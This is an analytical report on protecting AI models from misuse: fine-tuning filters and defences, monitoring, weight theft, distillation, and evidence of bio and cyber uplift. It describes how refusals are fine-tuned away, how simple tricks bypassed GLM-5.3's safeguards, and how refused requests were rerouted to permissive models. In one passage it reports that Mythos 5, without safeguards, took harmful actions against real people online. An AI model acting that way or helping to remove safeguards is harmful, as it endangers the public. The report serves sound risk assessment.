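Providers first run a classifier over the uploaded examples and reject sets with too much flagged content, according to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025). *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this kind of filter helps by fine-tuning a model on 5,000 examples, some of them harmful, and using a moderation model to count its unsafe answers to harmful requests. When a tenth of the examples were harmful, filtering them first reduced unsafe answers from 46.2 to 35.0 percent. When half were harmful, it reduced them from the same 46.2 percent to only 41.2 percent.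 The filter misses 7.71 percent of harmful examples, which would be about 39 in the first case and 193 in the second. The same moderation model did the filtering and the scoring, which probably makes the filter look more effective than it is, since the examples it misses will tend to teach unsafe answers that it also misses.

*Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) shows that screening examples one at a time also has a basic weakness that a better classifier would not fix.

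Lisa itself changes the training. The company alternates between runs on its own safety examples and runs on the customer's data. In each run it penalises the model for moving far from where the previous run ended. The two kinds of run minimise

safety run: f(w) + (ρ/2) · ‖w − w_c‖²

customer run: h(w) + (ρ/2) · ‖w − w_s‖²

Here f is the loss on the safety examples, h is the loss on the customer's examples, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The weights are w_c at the end of the last customer run and w_s at the end of the last safety run.

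To illustrate the penalty, suppose a model has a single weight, w. The safety loss is ½w², which is lowest at w = 0, and the customer's loss is ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. Without a penalty, each run undoes the one before if it lasts long enough, so training that ends on the customer's data leaves w at 1, as if there had been no safety examples. With ρ = 1, w ends up alternating between 1/3 and 2/3. With ρ = 10, it ends at about 0.52, close to the ½ that minimises the sum of the two losses.

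In the main test, each cycle had 100 steps on safety examples and 900 on the customer's data. Averaged over customer datasets that were 0 to 30 percent harmful, Lisa reduced unsafe answers from 48.3 to 39.6 percent. Accuracy on the customer's task, judging whether film reviews were positive, fell from 95.3 to 94.8 percent, and training took about 8 percent longer. About 35 percent of answers were unsafe even when the customer's data was entirely harmless, with or without Lisa, so Lisa prevented roughly two thirds of the increase caused by harmful examples. Alternating without the penalty left 46.1 percent of answers unsafe. In a separate series of tests, an average of 34.2 percent of answers were unsafe with both a filter and Lisa, compared with 39 to 40 percent with only one of them and 45.9 percent with neither.

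Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, found that longer training or a higher learning rate weakened Lisa and several other defences, and that some customers need such training to get good results. Their own method repairs the model afterwards, however the customer trained it. It gives each weight w_j a score,

score_j = |w_j| · ‖X_j‖,

where ‖X_j‖ measures the strength of the signals that reach the weight while the model processes harmful examples. A high score means that the weight contributes a lot to what the model does with such text. Antidote sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, usually a fifth of them. This reduced unsafe answers from 73.5 to 60.9 percent on average and accuracy on the task from 95.0 to 93.1 percent. Under the same training, Lisa left 63.8 percent unsafe.

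These gains are modest, and the methods' designers measured them by simulating a customer who did not try to get round the defence. A company using either method would still have to test each tuned model for safety. Performance on the customer's own task would not show whether a model was safe, because in the Lisa experiments the models did that task about equally well whether or not their training data contained harmful examples.

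OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that researchers used in 2023 to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which is scheduled for January 14 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The notice gives no reason for the closure, so it isn't evidence that the defences failed. It covers only self-serve fine-tuning, so large customers may still be able to make private arrangements. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, one of the most capable models on sale, lists no fine-tuning service.

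### Watching users and withdrawing models

A developer that keeps its weights private can also see what its users do. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases ranged from cyberattacks and state surveillance to biological research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic disrupted the operations, used what it learned to improve its safeguards, and shared information with authorities and other companies where it thought appropriate. It could have done little of this if the people involved had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

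Anthropic's list covers only the misuse it detected, and monitoring can fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that the company disclosed in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's document, explains that the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the firms that supplied them, used the models during the lapse. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

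In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, fearing that hostile users could get round the models' safeguards. It ordered the company to keep out foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that general access to Fable returned at the end of the month. The developer of an open-weight model could not have complied with such an order. The episode also showed that a company may know little about its customers.

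### One model, two kinds of access

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. When the safeguards flag a request, a less capable model usually answers it. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through programmes in which Anthropic verifies their identity.

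Data filtering can't remove the knowledge people use to attack computer systems without also removing what they need to defend them. With tiered access, a company can leave that knowledge in the model and offer it to a hospital's security team while withholding it from users it hasn't vetted.

The arrangement can inconvenience legitimate users outside the verified group. When Anthropic introduced it in June, it set the safeguards cautiously and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI seems to sort its customers similarly, since its notice retiring one cybersecurity model directs them to "the most capable cyber model available to you".

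Access controls also have to cover everyone who works with the model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key in April 2026 that let them query several Anthropic models. They could query one of these, an earlier restricted model called Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and could end the breach completely because the contractors never had access to the weights.

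### Keeping the weights from being stolen

Fable's additional safeguards are classifiers that run alongside the model. A thief who copied the weights would not get the classifiers, and so would have the equivalent of Mythos without applying for access. The thief could then fine-tune away any remaining refusals.

Someone who stole the weights would also avoid the cost of training the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND also notes that at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had already leaked permanently.

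RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. They then defined five security levels based on which attackers each level should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, ordinary commercial security products |
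| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
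| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

A limit on outgoing data is useful because the weights of a leading model fill terabytes. If a machine can send out only 100 kilobytes a second, copying one terabyte takes 116 days, which gives the company time to notice. However, the same limit would allow only about 25,000 tokens of text a second, far too few for a popular service. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits could be very effective without seriously affecting legitimate use, while others thought they would not be very effective and would seriously affect legitimate use.

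They disagreed even more about the top two levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND itself concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the measures could take years to put in place.

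Anthropic adopted its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says they are meant to prevent catastrophic misuse and protect the weights from theft. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security standard is meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or governments that use newly devised methods of attack. Anthropic adds that no leading AI developer, itself included, can yet stop these attackers. The standard is therefore closest to RAND's SL3.

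The company's recommendations for the industry go further. They call for SL4 and for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Outsiders can hardly check any of this. The August report lists ten controls on access to the weights, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. It attaches caveats to six of them, but the public version redacts the caveats and doesn't show which six controls they apply to. Companies have good reason not to publish their weak points, but without the caveats readers can't tell how much protection the controls provide.

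Anthropic expects theft of its model weights to become harder to prevent, because it is spreading its models across more data centres, some less secure than others, and the models are improving faster than its defences. Stricter customer checks and better protection against copying also make stolen weights more valuable, because they block easier ways to use the model for harm.

A company also has to protect what its staff know about building models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the organisation's framework to this knowledge and notes that some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Limiting outgoing data does not prevent such leaks. The recipient would still have to pay for training, so this kind of leak is slower to exploit than stolen weights.

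### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation doesn't require access to the original model's weights. A rival company can ask a closed model many questions and train its own model on the answers. The copy will be imperfect, but it will run on the rival's machines without any of the original's filters.

Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them makes another model clearly better at coding, cyber offence or biology, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Transcripts are more useful for copying a model if they show how it reached its answers, so the company shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning. With Fable 5, a smaller model also rewrites many of the comments the main model makes between tool calls. To test these measures, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts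 of real use. The measures clearly reduced what the models gained in coding and cyber offence, but the results for biology were mixed. The company calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get round them.

Blocking dangerous answers should also limit what someone can copy by training another model on the answers, since Lee and colleagues' distilled models did not learn what unlearning had hidden. By the same reasoning, a rival who copies Fable this way mostly gets the weaker model's answers on subjects the safeguards cover. But the copy still learns general programming skills, much of which are useful for attacking computer systems.

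On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Two days later, in a threat report, Anthropic also accused Chinese laboratories including DeepSeek and Moonshot of copying its models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). Developers do use it routinely, and it isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models.

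The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The more distillation helps, the more a closed developer gains by protecting its outputs. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all publish the weights of some of their models, so abilities copied from a closed model can end up in weights that anyone can download and fine-tune.

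### Between open and closed

Several schemes would let people run all or most of a model on their own machines without being able to retrain it freely, but none is yet practical on a large scale.

In split deployment, the developer releases some of the model's layers and keeps the rest on its servers. The two parts have to exchange internal states for every token. A state of 8,000 two-byte numbers takes up 16 kilobytes, so reading a document of 100,000 tokens means sending 1.6 gigabytes. Writing is slow too, because each new token requires a reply from the server. A network delay of 50 milliseconds would limit the model to 20 tokens a second, even if the computing took no time. Withholding fewer layers makes the service cheaper to run but makes it easier for an attacker to train replacements for the missing ones.

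Hardware locking means encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt and run them. It relies on confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a promising way to secure weights, but in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for large-scale use. They were thinking of machines in guarded data centres, whereas a user who has the chip at home can spend months trying to break into it. A single success would produce a copy of the weights that anyone could share. Every honest user would also have to buy approved hardware.

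Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so in principle a user could run a model without seeing its weights. It has typically made computing thousands of times slower. If prices rose in line with computing costs, a thousandfold slowdown would raise the price of Fable 5.2's output from $40 to $40,000 per million tokens. The answer would also be encrypted under the developer's key, so the user would have to send it to the developer for decryption.

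A staged release is much easier to arrange. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers offer partial access before publishing the weights, so they can watch for unexpected uses and change their plans. But developers lose this control as soon as the weights are public.

### What restriction costs

Critics of closed models object that restricting access to the weights makes independent research harder. The TamperBench experiments were possible only because outsiders had the weights of every model they attacked. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, allowed independent safety research on a model close to the leading ones. With closed models, researchers can do only what the company allows. In 2023 they could test how well GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals survived fine-tuning because OpenAI sold fine-tuning to the public. After January 6, they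 will no longer be able to run that experiment through OpenAI's self-serve platform.

Companies do give some outsiders deeper access. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards and found that it sometimes took harmful actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models mainly because of that test. Such access can produce important findings, but the company chooses who gets it.

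Monitoring reduces users' privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. It argues that an attack may consist of many requests that each look harmless, and says it caught several real attacks only by comparing requests over time. Some business customers can use Fable 5.2 without Anthropic keeping their data, and Anthropic is preparing a system that would store the data on a customer's own infrastructure and check it there automatically. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't have to send their questions to anyone.

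Critics also argue that restriction concentrates power. Anthropic decides who may use Mythos, and the government's ban on foreign nationals in June 2026 led the company to suspend two models for everyone. Bove reports that the government then let more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies use Mythos before anyone else. In the most restricted tier, only the developer can use the model. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic has such a model and does not currently plan to release it. An analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) if other companies slowed down and it did not.

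The June suspension showed customers outside the United States that their access to a closed American model depends on decisions by a foreign company and a foreign government. Customers who have already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it regardless of those decisions.

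## How much harm can a model without safeguards do today?

Restricting access to a model's weights burdens users, researchers and competitors. Whether that is justified depends on how much harm someone could do with an open-weight model after fine-tuning away its refusals. The answer varies by kind of harm, so each kind needs its own assessment. The common claim that models are not yet capable enough to give a malicious person anything he couldn't get elsewhere is well supported for some harms, but was already wrong for others in 2024.

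### Marginal risk

The argument rests on a comparison. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the marginal risk of an open-weight model as the risk its release adds beyond what closed models, the internet and other tools already allow:

marginal risk = (risk with the release) − (risk without it).

A model that recites facts about a dangerous virus adds no risk if an encyclopedia contains the same facts.

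Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone who claims a marginal risk from open models to say who would do what with the model, how much of that harm already happens, and what defences exist. That person should then give evidence that open models add to the harm, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these six steps and found six incomplete. The dangers those six described could still be real, but the studies had not shown that open models made them worse.

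Kapoor and colleagues also considered the use of models to find software flaws, a cybersecurity example, and judged the marginal risk to be low in early 2024. Attackers already had automated tools for this, the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find the flaws first. This judgement assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools, and that more capable models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

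Marginal risk can mislead when models are released in quick succession. Each new model is compared with a world that already contains the previous one, so a long series of small increases may never cause alarm. If each of ten releases raises a risk by 10 percent, the risk ends up at 2.6 times its original level. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and recommends deciding how much total risk is tolerable before measuring increments. It adds that marginal risk can also stay low as models improve if society's defences improve too.

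### Sexual imagery

Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a second example, sexual images made without the subject's consent. People made such images with photo-editing software long before open image models existed, and by 2020 users of a single chat bot had generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models removed most of the need for skill. Once someone fine-tunes a model to depict a particular woman and shares it, anyone who downloads it can make images of her.

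By early 2024, people had used open models to make vast amounts of this material, and several incidents had caused documented harm. Many open image models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can realistically recall them. Kapoor and colleagues think it is more feasible to act against the people who distribute the specialised models and the images.

People also use altered open image models to make child sexual abuse imagery. Kapoor and colleagues found only one misuse study complete, a 2023 study of this imagery by Thiel and colleagues. They warn that the volume of such images may overwhelm the police. Models were already capable enough to cause these harms in 2024. Making an image requires no laboratory or accomplices, and the image is harmful in itself.

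### What stands between information and a weapon

Even with a model's answers, someone trying to make and use a biological weapon has to obtain materials, do skilled laboratory work, test the result and find a way to spread it. According to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had about a billion dollars and scientists with doctorates, but still failed to use anthrax or botulinum toxin successfully. States have struggled too. According to an article summarised in CGSR (2026), an annotated bibliography from a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, AI can lower some barriers, but the biggest practical bottlenecks are real-world testing and delivery.

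A little arithmetic gives this argument its strongest form. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if the attacker gets the information right and then carries out everything else:

p(success) = p(information) × p(everything else).

If the internet already gives an attacker an 80 percent chance of getting the information right, a perfect model raises that to 100 percent and multiplies his overall chance of success by 1.25. The multiplier is the same whether his chance of succeeding with the right information is one in two or one in a thousand. In general, a model that helps only with information can't multiply the chance of success by more than 1/p(information), where p(information) is the chance of getting the information right without the model. This limit is small if the information was easy to get.

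The limit disappears if the model also helps with the practical work. Anthropic's safety testers point out that a website can't assist someone in real time when an unfamiliar process goes wrong. They expect sufficiently advanced models to provide tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually pick up from colleagues and rarely write down. That would raise the second factor in the formula, but experiments are needed to find out whether models can do it.

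### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an outsider could make it. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, could collect specialised training data and had a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss as such an attacker would, using OpenAI's best methods for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward.

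The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained two specialised versions. The biology version trained on biology problems with access to the web, with extra exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where the model was furthest behind human experts. The cybersecurity version trained on puzzles from hacking competitions, which it worked on in a computer terminal. The researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions.

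They compared the results with those of three Chinese open-weight models and o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level of its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
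|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written questions on biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Average of four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |

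On the long written questions, the fine-tuned model beat the experts' score of about 20 percent. It still did worse than the experts at debugging protocols, despite the extra exercises. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and giving it web access. Removing refusals costs very little, as the 2023 experiments showed, so an attacker with far less money might have achieved much of the same result.

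Training gpt-oss for cybersecurity barely improved its performance. The specialised version did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. The researchers also built five small simulated networks to attack, and no model, including o3, got through any of them without hints. They estimate that an attacker would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level ones. That many tries would be practical when searching a copy of a program for flaws, but on a live system they would probably expose the attacker. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too soon, and training it on hacking did little to fix those problems.

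Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. The finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them, which makes the finding more reassuring than it looks. However, it is less reassuring because they used small training sets and simple tools, and did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining.

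Even in August 2025, the margin below the High threshold was small. In July, OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach High even if no single release made a clear jump, and that small open models might reach it if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Open models have overtaken o3

o3 came out in April 2025. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released eight months after o3. The finding that an altered open model falls short of o3 therefore no longer describes the best open models.

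The comparison is less exact for biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. The model's general science scores were high, including 91.4 percent on a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. General ability is a reasonable guide to ability in biology, but it can't replace the specific tests that OpenAI ran.

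The evidence is better for cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 stalled after about step 11, as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model from November 2025, had got. A run cost about $46, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests of open models, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in software to break into it. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders, so they were easier targets than a well-run company's network.

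Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was even better at hacking. The company delayed publishing the weights because of the risk and initially gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It had published them by early September. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, Z.ai reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 and 78.0 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen. CAISI had measured 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2 on the same test, though the two organisations may have run it differently.

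Z.ai achieved its gains in coding and in longer independent tasks solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This weakens the most comforting result of the gpt-oss study, that fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. A year later, a well-funded developer gained a great deal by fine-tuning a stronger open model. Few attackers have a developer's resources, but they don't need them in this case because Z.ai published the fine-tuned model.

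*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic, which employs Fasano and colleagues, had restricted access to its Mythos Preview in April because that model could do the same. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Simple tricks got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has a commercial interest in such findings, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too.

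Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate of cybersecurity risk depended on defenders having better tools than attackers. Defenders had a head start of about five months with Mythos Preview, which trusted organisations used to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

### Trials with people

A test score measures what a model can do when experts write the questions. To measure uplift, or how much better people do with a model than without it, researchers give the model to some participants and compare their results with everyone else's. Kapoor and colleagues cite two such studies from early 2024, one by RAND and one by OpenAI. Neither found that language models significantly improved access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone.

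Those studies tested planning and searching for information. Some later work, such as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), also used tasks done at a computer. The few trials in a real laboratory, including one by Anthropic, were small or short.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The tasks resembled the stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants worked with a harmless virus. They received goals and a stocked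 laboratory, but had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but with so few successes, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Models could therefore have greatly lowered or greatly raised the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with models and 18.8 percent without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

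Other measures suggest a modest benefit. Of the participants with models, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, that group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62).

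The participants' experience helps explain why the effect was so small. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people with models found them less helpful as the eight weeks went on.

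This trial is the best direct evidence that practical obstacles limit what a novice can do with a model. It covers average novices using models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case, because newer biological tools make fewer errors and people are getting better at using models. They also suggest that people with training may gain more, because they can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. On the other hand, the trial supplied a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

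### What closed developers say about their own models

While the trial was running, the companies that made the models were already treating some of them as potentially dangerous. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections because of concern about chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent in July. In February 2026, OpenAI released *GPT-5.3-Codex*, a programming model, with the safeguards it reserves for High capability in cybersecurity, according to the model's safety document.

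These were precautions, since a company may treat a model as High simply because it can't rule out that the model has reached that level. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had access to Claude Opus 4 throughout, but it and the other models made little measurable difference to how many finished the core tasks. The precautions may still have been necessary, because the trial could easily have missed a real effect and a company has to worry about its most capable users as well as the average one.

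In its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic distinguishes between a novice recreating a known weapon and a sophisticated user carrying out dangerous research. It says its 2025 models, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help the sophisticated user, but that it "cannot make that same assurance" about today's models. It gives this doubt as the reason for Fable 5's strict biology safeguards.

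A developer's warning about its closed model also matters for open models that catch up with it. On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. So, at least in cybersecurity, anyone can download a model comparable to one that OpenAI thought needed strong protection. No published test makes the same comparison for biology. But GLM-5.2 matches the general ability of a closed model released five months after ChatGPT Agent, so it would be unsafe to assume that open models are still below the level at which OpenAI began taking precautions.

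### Working scientists and an unclear purpose

The September report also describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries. It does not claim that any of them intended harm, because the same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon.

In May 2026, a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that could make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned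 within days, then changed the platform to send requests Claude would refuse to other companies' more permissive models.

A second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models confined this work to its weakest models, which the company estimates helped mainly with clerical parts of the planning and analysis. In a third case, a customer of an illicit reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project was explicitly about weakening a virus. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and the researchers described largely medical aims.

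Anthropic prevented the work to varying degrees, although headlines such as *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) suggest that it prevented all of it. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, so they hardly interfered with the two toxin projects. The company banned the accounts after investigating, but the chikungunya research continued, with editorial help from Claude through other channels.

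Outside reviewers read the cases differently from the company. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, who called them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Volz that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. The evidence in the report supports the company's more cautious description. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

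The cases provide little evidence of how much a model without safeguards adds to the risk. These scientists had training and institutional support, and at least some had laboratories, so they didn't face most of the obstacles that defeated the novices in Hong and colleagues' study. They might also have done the same work more slowly without AI. But the cases undermine the assumption that the typical misuser is an amateur looking for instructions. They also show that people refused by a closed model will look for one that answers, and an open-weight model with its refusals removed would answer all of them.

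### No catastrophe so far

Nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty attack or a comparable disaster to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats the first large cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind as credible but still to come. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found no serious attack publicly attributed to the model, as Blanco reports. Lambert takes this as a reason to doubt the more alarming predictions.

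A clean record is weak evidence that the risk of a rare disaster is low. If the chance of one were 10 percent a year, there would still be a 73 percent chance of three years passing without one. The record is better evidence against frequent harm, such as a wave of large cyberattacks in the weeks after each release.

The record of misuse is also incomplete, because the developer of an open model can't see what people do with it on their own machines. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this privacy will change how attackers behave. He writes that hackers who used closed models risked exposing their methods and targets to the company, and that this seems to have held many of them back. He considers GLM-5.2 the first widely accepted open model that could carry out long tasks without that risk. If he is right, the quiet period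 before mid-2026 is weak evidence about what will happen after it.

Smaller attacks are already happening. According to Axios, the security company Dream found in August 2026 that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the attack isn't clear evidence of harm from open weights.

There is much more evidence about crime with closed models. Anthropic describes extortionists, probably linked to the ShinyHunters group, who used Claude to help break into companies. They stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic judges that individuals can now sustain campaigns that would have required many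 skilled people a year earlier.

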